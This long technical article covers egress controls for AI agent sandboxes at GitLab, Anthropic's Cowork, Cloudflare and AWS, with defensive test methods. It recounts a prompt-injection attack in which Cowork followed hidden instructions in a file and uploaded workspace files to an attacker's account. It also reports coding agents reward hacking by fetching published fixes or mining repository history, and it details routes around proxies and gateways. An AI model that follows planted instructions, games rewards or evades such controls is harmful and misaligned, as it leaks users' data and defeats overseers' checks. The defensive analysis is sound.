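That review does not cover everything the script runs. One of GitLab's examples installs the packages listed in a separate file, `requirements.txt`. A malicious package on that list could run its installation code outside the sandbox, where it could access the user's token, even if nobody had edited the reviewed file. Keeping the script short, as GitLab advises, and building the packages into the image beforehand both reduce this risk.

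### GitLab's self-test

GitLab has published a test flow called Sandbox Probe that organisations can use to check their own rules. The agent runs two prepared scripts and posts their output as a comment on the issue where somebody requested the test. It does not choose the checks or interpret the results, so the report does not depend on the model's judgement.

The report opens with the sandbox's status, either ACTIVE or NOT ACTIVE. ACTIVE means that the script found a sandbox configuration and that an attempt to write outside the permitted folders failed. In GitLab's default image, the script runs as root, the Linux account that ordinary file permissions do not restrict, so the failed write suggests that the sandbox blocked it. If the status is NOT ACTIVE, the remaining results probably describe an unprotected run.

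The 14 checks compare the intended configuration with the active one, try to write to permitted and protected folders, and request five domains. For the test, the project turns on the recommended list, allows `example.com`, and denies `pypi.org`, the Python package registry, which is on that list.

| Domain requested | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Rule it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Allowed | Allowed | Fixed destination |
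| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | Allowed | Recommended list |
| `pypi.org` | Refused | Refused | Denial overrides the recommended list |
| `example.com` | Allowed | Refused | Project additions count only in flexible mode |
| `httpbin.org` | Refused | Refused | Domain on no list |

GitLab ran the probe in both modes on 16 October 2026 and ran a revised version in flexible mode on 17 November. All 14 results matched expectations each time. An organisation that repeats the test in strict mode may get a different result for `registry.npmjs.org`, because a project cannot turn on the recommended list in that mode. If the group has left the list off, the proxy should refuse that domain too.

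For each refused domain, the log should contain a 403 (Forbidden) response from the proxy and the text `blocked-by-allowlist`. A timeout would be weaker evidence, because an outage can also cause one. The proxy gives the same message whether the project denied the domain, as with `pypi.org`, or the domain is on no list, as with `httpbin.org`. Somebody has to compare the result with the active configuration to find out why the proxy refused.

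The probe cannot test the block on reading SSH keys, because the default image has no folder for them. It also does not test traffic to `localhost`, private networks or link-local addresses (which include the cloud metadata address 169.254.169.254), because this traffic does not go through the proxy. The test project uses the default image and no setup script, so a pass does not show that a project with its own image is safe.

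### Proxy settings and enforced routing

The probe requests its five domains through the proxy, so it tests which requests the proxy allows. It doesn't test whether a program could bypass the proxy. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to deal with that possibility when they trained coding agents by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts many programming tasks and receives a reward when its solution passes the tests. An agent with internet access can earn the reward by finding the published solution.

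They write that proxy configuration is "connectivity, not containment", because the model can see variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` and remove them. Their system therefore blocks direct outgoing traffic in the network layer, outside the agent's control, and leaves open only a tunnel back to the training system and a proxy for software packages. Anthropic's runtime also removes the direct route on Linux, so a GitLab flow does not rely on the variables alone once its sandbox has started.

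Every Arctic-SWE sandbox also tests the block at start-up by trying to connect to three cloud metadata addresses. If any of them answers, the run fails. GitLab's probe covers more rules but runs only when somebody requests it. On a machine with no metadata service, the Arctic-SWE check would pass even if the network block were missing, so an organisation copying it should also try a direct connection to an outside server that it knows is working.

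Arctic-SWE also had a silent failure, in a second control. The repositories in its training images contained later versions of the code, including the finished fix, so the system deletes that history before the agent starts. The deletion commands tolerate errors so that a slow one cannot stop a run. In an earlier training run, the deletion had not happened, and a check for remaining references to later versions revealed this only after 240 steps. Checking the result can catch such a failure even when the commands report no error.

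### Scores before and after closing the network

Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Cursor removed the repositories' history and put the agents behind a proxy that allowed access only to package registries. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for one frontier model and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model.

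Cursor closed both channels at once, so these figures do not show how much of the fall came from closing the network. In Cursor's audit of 731 runs, a model acting as judge attributed 57% of the reward hacks (successes by an illegitimate shortcut) to finding the published fix on the web and 9% to searching the history. This suggests that closing the network may have accounted for more of the fall.

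Liu and colleagues found the reverse in a smaller test. When they opened both channels, a model's pass rate over 60 trials rose from 50% to 65%. Of the 39 successful runs, 19 used a shortcut: 17 took the fix from the history and 7 fetched code over the network, including 5 that did both. An agent can search the history without sending any traffic, so no proxy or firewall would have stopped the more common shortcut. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats network egress as one part of hardening training environments against reward hacking.

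Closing the network also made some legitimate tasks impossible. Liu and colleagues had to exclude nine of the 500 tasks in the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified because the tests for the correct solution needed internet access.

### A firewall outside the job

A GitLab job can use the network without the sandbox when the flow falls back, while the setup script runs, or when a custom image supplies a fake `srt`. In these cases, only network rules outside the job can limit its traffic. GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner's host. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, it recommends a NetworkPolicy for the job's containers. Either can also block private networks and the metadata address, which the self-test does not cover.

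These rules are coarser than the proxy's. A standard NetworkPolicy filters by IP address and port, so it cannot distinguish between two websites that share an address. It also has to allow whatever the setup script downloads. GitLab offers a hardened image that needs no outside internet access while a flow runs, so an organisation that uses it can set much stricter firewall rules. On GitLab.com, flows run on GitLab's own machines by default, so an organisation must supply its own runners to control the host firewall.

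### Trying a rule before enforcing it

A strict rule can break legitimate work, and administrators may not know in advance which destinations a flow needs. An audit mode records what a control would block but lets the action continue. GitLab's *Dependency Firewall* (2026) describes an audit mode for software packages, called warn mode. Once a team trusts its rules, the team switches to block mode, which stops the job and gives the reason.

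In audit mode, a network control only records traffic, so a theft would also go through. This mode is safest on test runs with no secrets and no untrusted content. NVIDIA suggests another method for OpenShell, its agent sandbox. The operator starts with minimal permissions, reads the log of refused connections and adds the missing destinations while the agent keeps running. The first runs will hit more refusals, but the agent is confined throughout.

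A sandbox should also refuse connections quickly and clearly. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes flows that tried to reach external tool servers listed in a repository. The sandbox blocked the connections, and the retries wasted time and filled the log with confusing errors. GitLab's fix is to skip those servers when the sandbox is on.

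Even a well-tested domain rule cannot distinguish a download from an upload to the same host. To distinguish them, a proxy needs TLS inspection and rules on both the path, which identifies the item requested, and the method, which indicates whether the program is fetching or sending data.

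## Claude Cowork: data sent out through an approved domain

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Most of its users are not programmers, so Anthropic did not want to rely on them to judge shell commands. When Cowork came out in January 2026, it ran in a Linux virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer. The VM had access to little of the computer beyond the workspace, the folder the user had chosen to share. An egress proxy limited the VM's connections to a short list of domains. On business plans, according to Pluto Security's *Claude Cowork security*, the list included GitHub, the package registries PyPI and npm, and api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API.

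In May 2026 Anthropic described an attack that began with a hostile file in the workspace, which contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the Files API, Anthropic's file storage service. Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly". The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

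The security company PromptArmor demonstrated the attack, which Willison (2026) noted on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic already knew of the weakness. Underhill (2025) reports in *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* that the researcher Johann Rehberger had revealed a similar attack on Claude's code interpreter in October 2025. The "Package managers only" network setting involved also allowed access to Anthropic's API. PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier report without fixing the problem, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). By 16 January, Anthropic was promising changes to the VM, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

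### What an allowlist entry permits

Cowork needed access to api.anthropic.com to use the model, but the allowlist entry for that domain also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because the entry permits every function a program can reach at that domain.

The other services on the list have the same problem, but the rule that would fix it differs.

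| Service | What the agent needs | What the domain also permits | What a rule can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Fetching repositories | Pushing files to a stranger's repository | The path, which names the operation and the repository |
| Package registry | Downloading packages | Publishing a package that anyone can download | The method, or sometimes the hostname |
| Model provider | Sending prompts and receiving replies | Storing files in any customer's account | The account behind the credential |

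The package registry is the easiest approved domain to restrict. Programs download packages with GET, the standard web request for retrieving something, and npm publishes them with PUT, so a proxy can allow GET and refuse everything else. This also blocks npm's vulnerability check, which uses POST to send a list of packages, but the packages still install. PyPI accepts uploads at a separate hostname, upload.pypi.org, so a rule that matches exact hostnames is enough to block them. Allowing `*.pypi.org` would permit uploads as well.

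Git, the tool that transfers code to and from GitHub, uses POST for both fetching and pushing, so a rule that allows only GET would block ordinary downloads. The proxy has to check the request's path instead. The path ends in `git-upload-pack` for a fetch and `git-receive-pack` for a push, and it includes the repository's owner and name. An administrator can therefore allow fetches from any repository and pushes only to the company's repositories. GitHub's separate API needs its own rules. Its GraphQL version handles reads and writes at a single path with the same method, so a proxy would have to examine the body of each request or block that path.

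An agent cannot have read-only access to a model provider, because every prompt uploads data. A rule that allowed the path for prompts but blocked the one for file storage would have stopped PromptArmor's upload. But Claude could still have sent the same text as a prompt under the attacker's key, and whether the attacker could then retrieve it would depend on what records the provider shows its customers. A rule that checks whose account each request uses can block both the upload and the prompt, so it does not depend on those records.

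Apart from the hostname rule for PyPI, all of these rules need TLS inspection.

### A proxy that checks the session's token

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API. Each VM receives a temporary token for its session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token. It therefore rejects the attacker's key, even though Anthropic's servers would accept it. The check doesn't depend on whether a file is sensitive or what Claude is trying to do.

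The proxy also blocks headers that would enable server-side fetching, in which the API's servers retrieve a web address for the client. The VM's allowlist does not apply to that connection because it starts in a data centre. Without the block, a program with a valid token might use Anthropic's servers to contact a site that the VM cannot reach, and could put data in the address it asks them to fetch.

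The repair covers only api.anthropic.com. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* examined the certificates that programs in the VM received in March 2026. The proxy was decrypting traffic to that domain, but it passed connections to GitHub, PyPI and npm through without decrypting them and checked only the hostname. A hostile file that supplied a GitHub account would have faced the same hostname check that failed in January.

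### Inside or outside the virtual machine

Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because, it argues, the origin of a request is clear only there. Its API servers receive a valid key and an ordinary upload, and cannot detect that the files came from someone else's workspace. A proxy that serves a single VM can link the upload to that workspace.

This is a good argument against doing the check on the API servers, but a weaker one against putting the proxy just outside the VM, at its only exit, because every request there also comes from a known session. A proxy outside the VM would also be harder to tamper with. Pluto Security found that the VM's main service, coworkd, ran as root with its security hardening turned off, and that the VM had no firewall rules of its own. Malicious code that gained root access could in principle disable a proxy running inside the VM. If an outer allowlist still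 permitted api.anthropic.com, the attacker's key would then work again.

Pluto Security says the decrypting proxy runs on the host, outside the VM. But the certificates Pluto found list coworkd as their issuer, which fits Anthropic's account better.

In Anthropic's newer cloud sessions, all traffic leaving the sandbox goes through an outside proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. This is much closer to Anderson's requirements that a monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Cloud sessions have been the default since July 2026, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), although existing desktop deployments can still run locally.

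The overview describes that proxy as a check on destinations and does not mention a check on tokens. The two checks belong together, because checking only destinations at the outside proxy would repeat the January mistake, and a token check inside the sandbox is only as secure as the sandbox's own software. Anthropic issues the tokens and runs the outside proxy, so it could presumably do both checks there.

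Traffic from cloud sessions leaves from Anthropic's servers, so the customer's own proxy and EDR can't monitor it. Network access is off by default for Enterprise organisations, and those that turn it on depend on Anthropic's proxy.

### How TLS inspection works

When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks the server's certificate, which contains the server's hostname and the signature of a certificate authority (CA). Every computer has a trust store, a list of the CAs it accepts. A CA on that list can normally sign a certificate for any hostname. TLS inspection relies on this, so the organisation creates its own CA and adds it to the trust store.

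1. A program asks the proxy for a connection to api.anthropic.com.
2. The proxy connects to the real server and checks its certificate.
3. The proxy creates a second certificate for api.anthropic.com and signs it with the organisation's CA.
4. The program finds that CA in its trust store and accepts the certificate.
5. The proxy decrypts each request, applies its rules and encrypts the request again for the real server.

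Some programs refuse at the fourth step. Many Python programs use a list of CAs from the certifi package instead of the computer's trust store. An administrator can usually add the organisation's CA to such a list, but has to do it for each tool. Other programs accept only a particular certificate or key, partly to detect interception. This is called pinning, and the administrator normally has to exempt the servers these programs connect to from inspection.

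Since Android 7.0, apps have by default ignored CAs that users add. Microsoft's Android apps keep this default, and Microsoft's *Tenant restrictions* warns that controls that depend on TLS inspection do not work with them. Microsoft also tells customers to exempt two of its device registration addresses from TLS inspection, because devices identify themselves there with their own certificates and the proxy does not have the private keys. For exempted traffic, the proxy checks only the hostname.

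Inspection also creates privacy and security risks. On an employee's laptop, the proxy can read passwords, medical messages and bank details, and a badly configured logging rule can store them. The CA's private key becomes a valuable target, because a thief who can intercept traffic could use it to impersonate almost any website to every computer that trusts the CA. Programs also no longer see the real server's certificate, so they can't tell if the proxy has accepted a forged one.

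These drawbacks are much smaller in a sandbox. Cowork's VM creates a new CA every time it starts and keeps the private key only in memory. The browser and email program on the same laptop do not trust this CA, so a stolen key would be useful only against that VM, and only until it restarts. The proxy reads the agent's traffic, which may include confidential files from the workspace, but not the employee's private browsing. Anthropic also builds the VM's software image, so it can test the installed programs with the CA in advance.

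Compatibility can still be a problem when the agent installs new software. Pluto Security notes that Python programs using certifi can connect to PyPI because the proxy does not decrypt that connection. If Anthropic decrypted traffic to PyPI or GitHub to apply finer rules, more tools would probably fail.

Inspection inside the VM misses whatever the agent does outside it. Cowork can control the user's own Chrome browser, with the user's cookies, and that traffic bypasses the VM's proxy. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers its product for US government agencies, says that the egress allowlist does not apply to web search or to connectors, the links to services such as Microsoft 365. The product has no built-in DLP, and Anthropic refers agencies to their own network proxy for content inspection. An organisation that wants to check connector traffic therefore still needs TLS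 inspection on the laptop, with its drawbacks.

### Restricting which account a request uses

Companies faced a version of the Cowork problem long before they used agents. Microsoft's customers share hostnames such as outlook.office.com, so a company that blocks one to keep employees out of other organisations' accounts also blocks access to its own email.

In Microsoft's solution, the corporate proxy decrypts sign-in requests and adds a header listing the permitted tenants (a tenant is one customer's part of a shared service). Microsoft then issues access tokens only for those tenants. Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft table of other services that accept such headers, including ChatGPT, Claude and Dropbox. The amount of traffic a company has to decrypt varies by service. Perimeter 81's *Tenant restrictions* lists two sign-in addresses for Microsoft 365,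 but all of google.com's subdomains for Google Workspace.

A check at sign-in would not have stopped the Cowork upload, because the API key came in with the hostile file and nobody had to sign in. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes the same problem with tokens, which an attacker can obtain elsewhere and bring onto a company device without signing in again. Microsoft's newer system can also check accounts when a program accesses data, but that depends on settings on Windows devices. A header from a corporate proxy provides only the sign-in check.

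Anthropic's version of tenant restrictions does cover API keys. According to its *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the corporate proxy adds a header naming the allowed organisations, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other organisation's account. If Cowork's traffic had passed through a proxy that added this header, Anthropic's servers should have rejected the upload. Without the header, those servers have no information about whose network a request came from.

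Cowork's token rule is stricter than the header because it accepts only one session's credential, while the header accepts any account in the organisation. A key stolen from a colleague would pass the header check but fail the token check. The header also works only with services that support it, such as GitHub. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) says its header applies to web, API and git requests and can name up to 20 enterprises.

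A small mistake in the proxy's settings can undo this protection. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, written for government agencies, tells administrators to delete any copy of the header that a program has supplied before adding their own. A proxy that only adds a second copy seems to work because ordinary programs never send the header, but a program that does send it may get around the restriction. To test for this, an administrator can set the proxy to allow only a tenant the agency does not own, then send a request that already contains the agency's real tenant in the header. The service should refuse the request with a 403 response.

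Anthropic rejects requests with a malformed header but doesn't restrict requests without one, so a sandbox or firewall also has to block every route around the proxy.

Some services avoid the need for decryption by giving customers separate hostnames. GitHub offers companies their own subdomain of ghe.com, so an ordinary hostname rule can distinguish their repositories from everyone else's. Claude for Government has a hostname where personal Claude accounts cannot sign in, but several agencies use that service, so an agency that wants to block the other agencies' accounts still needs the header.

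### Custom and established components

Anthropic draws a general lesson from the incident, that the software a company builds itself is more likely to fail than established isolation software.

The Cowork upload is poor evidence for this, because the fault was in the decision to allow the whole domain. The proxy correctly applied the rule Anthropic had given it, and a well-tested commercial proxy with the same list would also have let the upload through. Microsoft describes domain filtering as failing on shared hostnames in general, whoever made the filter.

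Other incidents support Anthropic better. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it. In one of them, a project's settings file could start a command. A defect in Anthropic's code also kept the sandbox runtime from enforcing its network limits when the allowlist was empty. OSV's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes a case closer to the Cowork one, because the mistake was again in what a list allowed. Claude Code's list of "safe" commands was broad enough to let an attacker read a file and send it out without the user's confirmation.

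These examples all come from one company, Anthropic, which gives no figures on how often attackers or testers targeted each component. The two kinds of component also do different jobs. A hypervisor, the software that runs a VM, has to keep the VM separate from its host, and that job is much the same in every product. The allowlist proxy had to reflect what Cowork needed from each service, which no outside supplier could have decided for Anthropic. Custom components may fail more often partly because they contain the product-specific decisions.

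Pluto Security found that the decrypting proxy in Anthropic's fix uses goproxy, an open-source library, to intercept connections. A widely used library reduces the risk of errors in handling certificates and web requests. Anthropic still had to write the rule about session tokens itself, and anyone who adds GitHub or npm to an allowlist has to work out a similar rule for that service.

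## Cloudflare and AWS: gateways that hold credentials and apply rules

The token check that Anthropic added to Cowork makes an attacker's key useless, but the VM still holds a working token. In Claude Code on the web, the cloud version of its coding agent, Anthropic keeps the valuable credential outside the sandbox, where a proxy adds it to each request. This method is called credential injection.

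The credential here is the token for a user's code on GitHub. When the agent pushes a change, git logs in to the proxy with a separate, limited credential. According to Anthropic, the proxy verifies this credential, checks which repository and branch the push would change, attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. For example, if the session may change only a branch called `fix-login`, the proxy refuses a push to `main`.

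A push request has the repository in its path and the branches in its body, so the proxy has to read both. Checking the branches makes the proxy stricter than the GitHub token it adds, which applies to whole repositories. A program in the sandbox has no GitHub token to steal, whereas a GitLab flow keeps the user's token available for Git operations. The agent can still put bad code or a password on the permitted branch, where anyone can read it if the repository is public.

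### A handler for each host

Anthropic's git proxy handles only git traffic. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its worldwide network, lets customers write similar checks for any web service. In April 2026 it added outbound Workers to its sandboxes for agents and other untrusted code. A Worker is a small program that the customer writes and Cloudflare runs. An outbound Worker runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) explains that the customer can write a separate function for each host, called a handler, which can log, change or refuse any request to that host.

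Suppose an agent needs a file from a company's private code server, which in Cloudflare's example is `my-internal-vcs.dev`.

1. A program in the sandbox requests the file over HTTPS, without a password or key.
2. Cloudflare's software intercepts the connection and decrypts it.
3. It checks the hostname against the list of denied hosts and then the list of allowed ones.
4. The handler for that host uses the sandbox's ID to look up the right key in a storage service outside the sandbox.
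5. The handler copies the request, puts the key in a header and sends the copy to the code server.
6. The code server receives an ordinary authenticated request and returns the file, which Cloudflare passes back to the sandbox.

The agent gets the file but never holds the key. If the operator replaces the key, the next request uses the new one. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), decryption relies on a separate temporary certificate authority for each sandbox, whose private key stays outside the sandbox. Programs do not need to know about the proxy, so web tools that ignore the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable work too.

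In Cloudflare's sample code, the handler overwrites any value the program has put in the header. If a hostile file supplied an attacker's key, as in the Cowork attack, the handler would replace it with the company's key. This protection fails if the service also accepts a key elsewhere, such as in another header or in the web address.

### Gaps between the handlers

According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, a sandbox can reach the whole internet unless the customer turns this off or sets an allowlist. Writing a handler for one host therefore doesn't restrict the others. Handlers receive only web traffic, on ports 80 and 443, so when internet access is on, traffic on any other port leaves unchecked.

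With internet access off, Cloudflare blocks those ports but still allows DNS lookups through its own DNS servers. Cloudflare says this prevents a program from sending data to a DNS server of its choice. But Cloudflare's servers would normally forward a lookup for a made-up name under an attacker's domain, so a program could still send data out in such names unless the servers filter them first, as Claude Code's proxy does.

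Plain containers also have the outbound Workers feature, but Cloudflare leaves HTTPS decryption off for them by default. Until the developer turns it on, the handlers receive no HTTPS requests.

A customer can also change the rules while a sandbox is running. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the customer's program allows access to GitHub and npm, installs software packages and then switches to a handler that refuses all web requests. The switch happens outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot reverse it. A malicious package could still send data to an allowed host during installation, so the customer should add confidential files only after the switch.

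Cloudflare's order of precedence can also undermine the switch. A handler for a particular host takes priority over a general one, so if GitHub has its own handler for adding a token, a general handler that refuses everything will not block requests to GitHub. To block them, the customer has to remove or replace that handler, or put GitHub on the denied list, which Cloudflare checks first.

### Comparing tokens

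Without a gateway, the usual choice is to store an ordinary API token in a file or environment variable. This is simple to set up, but any program that reads the token can use it until it expires or somebody revokes it.

A short-lived identity token reduces the damage from theft. The platform that runs the agent issues this signed token to state which workload the agent is, often using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). The agent exchanges it for an access token that expires soon, and the platform can cancel the identity token when the task ends. Cloudflare's main objection is that many services do not accept identity tokens, so the platform has to build its own token exchange for those services. A prompt injection can also steal and use a token within seconds, before it expires.

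| What the agent holds | What a thief gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API token | Everything the token permits, until it expires or somebody cancels it | The operator has to replace tokens regularly |
| Short-lived identity token | The same kind of access, for a short time | Many services do not accept it |
| Limited credential for a proxy | At most, the operations the proxy allows | Somebody has to write checks for each service |
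| A placeholder, or nothing | Nothing that the service accepts | The gateway has to decrypt traffic and store the real secret |

An identity token shows the remote service which agent is making a request, whereas a shared injected key makes every sandbox look like the same customer. Giving each sandbox its own key, as in Cloudflare's example, also solves this problem. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced a service in December 2026 that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). A gateway could use such an identity to decide which secret to add.

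### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cloudflare's sample handlers check each request separately. AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which controls agents' use of tools, originally did the same. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a rule that lets an agent issue refunds of less than $500. He argues that a rule in the gateway applies whatever the agent does, because no prompt can change it. But Cedar, the language the rule is written in, evaluates one request at a time, so a hijacked agent could issue a hundred refunds of $499 without breaking the rule.

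In the summer of 2026 AWS open-sourced Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists operators that check whether an event happened within a given period, count events or distinct values, or add up amounts. In an example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if somebody approved the sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour.

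AWS applied this language to a whole sandbox in October 2026, when it released Strands Box as a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, like Claude Code's on macOS, and routes the agent's actions through four checkpoints, as Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes:

- an interpreter for shell commands
- an interpreter for Python code
- a broker for MCP servers
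- a gateway for network traffic

Each checkpoint queries a policy engine, which denies any action that no rule permits. All four checkpoints write to the same event history.

### The customer-data rule

One of AWS's example rules blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder. Other rules might allow the agent to read that folder and contact a partner's website.

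At 10:00 the agent contacts the website. The history contains no read of customer data, so the engine allows the request. At 10:05 a Python script opens a customer file. The Python interpreter submits the read to the engine, which allows it, and the event goes into the history. At 10:10 a shell command sends the website the same request as before. The engine finds the earlier read in the history and blocks the request, even though a different tool read the file.

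A static allowlist cannot express this rule, because it treats a request the same way at 10:00 and 10:10. The administrator would have to block the website all day or leave it open after the read. A Cloudflare handler could keep a record of earlier requests, but it could not detect that a script had opened a file. Strands Box can, because its checkpoints cover actions inside the sandbox as well as traffic leaving it.

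The rule depends only on whether the agent has read the customer data, so it still applies when the agent has compressed or encoded a file, which could get the file past DLP. However, the rule also blocks harmless requests, such as looking up documentation. If the agent contacts its language model through the same gateway, the administrator presumably has to exempt that address too, and the model's provider may then receive the customer data.

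Other rules require an earlier step that the agent can take just to satisfy the rule. One allows `git push` only after the tests have passed, but an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass. Another, from AWS's documentation for AgentCore, allows a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up in the past hour. This would catch an invented account number, but if the lookup tool accepts any account, a hijacked agent could look up the attacker's account first.

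AgentCore applies its rules to the history of a policy session, which is a series of related requests. If an agent reads customer data and saves a summary in one session, then sends the summary in another, a rule limited to one session will not connect the two events.

### A rate limit

In AWS's walkthrough of Strands Box, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post to the messaging service Slack three times in ten minutes. If it posts at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:05, the gateway refuses a fourth post at 10:07 with a 403 response that names the rule. The agent can then wait until the first post is more than ten minutes old before trying again. This response is clearer than that of GitLab's proxy, which does not show which rule blocked a domain. However, it also shows a hijacked agent which limit it has reached.

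At its release, AWS's Dogwood measured the time periods in its rules back from the current request, so a limit of $100 a day would mean $100 in any 24 hours. Rules tied to the clock were still on the roadmap.

Rate limits work best against harm that builds up, such as repeated payments. They do little against data theft, because a single Slack message can contain a password.

Parallel requests can defeat a badly written limit. AWS gives the example of an agent that may transfer $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through and the agent transfers $6,000. If the rule adds up requests instead, which takes a one-word change, the engine refuses the third because it would exceed the limit. This version may also count transfers that later fail, which could block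 legitimate ones.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

Strands Box's gateway also injects credentials. The agent holds a placeholder for each configured API key, and the gateway substitutes the real key as each request leaves. The gateway signs requests to AWS instead, because AWS requires a signature calculated from the secret key rather than the key itself.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that credentials that never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whether a user, the model or an attacker is responsible. But the agent can still use the credential through the gateway. If a handler adds a GitHub token to every request, a hijacked agent can do anything the token permits, such as deleting a branch. It might also ask a service to create a new key, which would enter the sandbox in the reply.

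The gateway therefore needs rules about what the agent may do with each credential. Anthropic's git proxy checks the branch, but Cloudflare's basic injection example adds the secret to every request for the host without applying any such rule. The customer can restrict the methods and paths in the handler, or use a token with fewer permissions.

A gateway that stores secrets for many agents is also a more valuable target than a sandbox with one token. Cloudflare runs its handlers on the same machine as the sandbox, so an attacker who escaped from the sandbox would be closer to the secrets. The news site Forkast reports that a flaw called SharedRoot allowed this kind of escape from the VM in local Claude Cowork sessions. Separate keys for each sandbox limit the damage if an attacker steals one key, but not if the attacker takes over the store that holds them all.

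### Files that bypass the history

Strands Box can apply a rule only to events that its checkpoints record. An administrator can use the settings file, `box.toml`, to give the agent direct access to certain files. The operating system alone then decides whether a program may open those files. The policy engine does not check this access, and the event history does not record it.

If an administrator grants direct access to the customer-data folder, the rule about outgoing requests stays in the policy but stops working for those files, because the engine has no record of the agent reading them. AWS's solution is to leave such files off the direct-access list so that the agent has to open them through the interpreters. This may be inconvenient for compiled programs that open files themselves, because they would presumably need direct access.

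### More code to trust

To record actions inside the sandbox, Strands Box needs two interpreters, a broker and a gateway that can decrypt and alter traffic. An attacker who finds a fault in any of them may be able to get round the rules. Brooker acknowledges this trade-off, warning that "bugs could mean bypassed policy" (quoted by Help Net Security). AWS wrote the code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it with random and malformed input. The code still falls far short of Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

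Cloudflare's customers write part of the trusted code themselves. Even Cloudflare's announcement contains a faulty example. Its handler fetches a file from the sandbox's own storage area, then tries to read from a different store using a variable that the code never defines. That mistake would probably just make the request fail, but a mistake in a hostname or path check could let data out.

Rules can be wrong too. Brooker says Dogwood rules can be hard to read and write, but that leading coding agents already write them well. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents and records. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to check the drafts for conflicts and unintended access. Before accepting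 a change, a team can see which recorded actions it would block.

Such analysis can find contradictions between rules, but people still have to decide whether the rules express what the company wants. It may also not cover the rules where it would be most useful. When AWS released Dogwood, it said that Cedar's formal analysis tools did not work with conditions about earlier events.

### Independent testing

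Nobody outside the three companies appears to have published a security test of the git proxy, outbound Workers or Strands Box. The descriptions come from their makers, directly or through the trade press, and none includes a measured rate of blocked attacks. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says customers need ways to check whether a provider's controls work as intended, especially when the same company supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security controls.

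Strands Box is the easiest of the three for outsiders to examine, because AWS has published its code. It is also the newest, and Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* advises users to pin their version, staying on a known release until they choose to update. AWS warns that Dogwood's published interpreter is for learning and testing, not production. A production system also needs an event log with trustworthy timestamps and authenticated events, because a missing or forged event can change a decision.

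An organisation can test its own setup with harmless data. To check credential injection, it can configure a fake key for a server it controls, then compare what programs in the sandbox can read with what the server receives. To check the customer-data rule, it can read a dummy file through the shell, Python and a direct grant in turn, and try to send a request after each read. The direct-grant test should reveal the gap in the history. Sending several requests at once will show whether a rate limit counts them when they arrive or only when they finish.

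## The Silent Egress experiment: what data-loss prevention catches

The gateways from Cloudflare and AWS assess a request mainly by its destination, its credential and the events before it, while data-loss prevention (DLP) examines the data it contains. In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at the online marketplace eBay tested both kinds of control on an agent that a web page had tricked into leaking a key. Their DLP rules were very simple. Commercial products have more methods, but most of those methods depend on the data keeping a recognisable form.

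### How DLP recognises data

The simplest method is to match a pattern, such as three digits, two digits and four digits for a US Social Security number. Many harmless numbers fit such patterns, so some rules also verify a checksum, a part of the value that can be recalculated from the rest. For a payment card, the tool doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds everything up and checks that the total is divisible by 10. About one random number in ten passes. Newer access keys have much stronger checksums. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention*, a log of changes to its DLP product, describes keys with a fixed opening and a 32-bit checksum that a random string would match about once in four billion tries.

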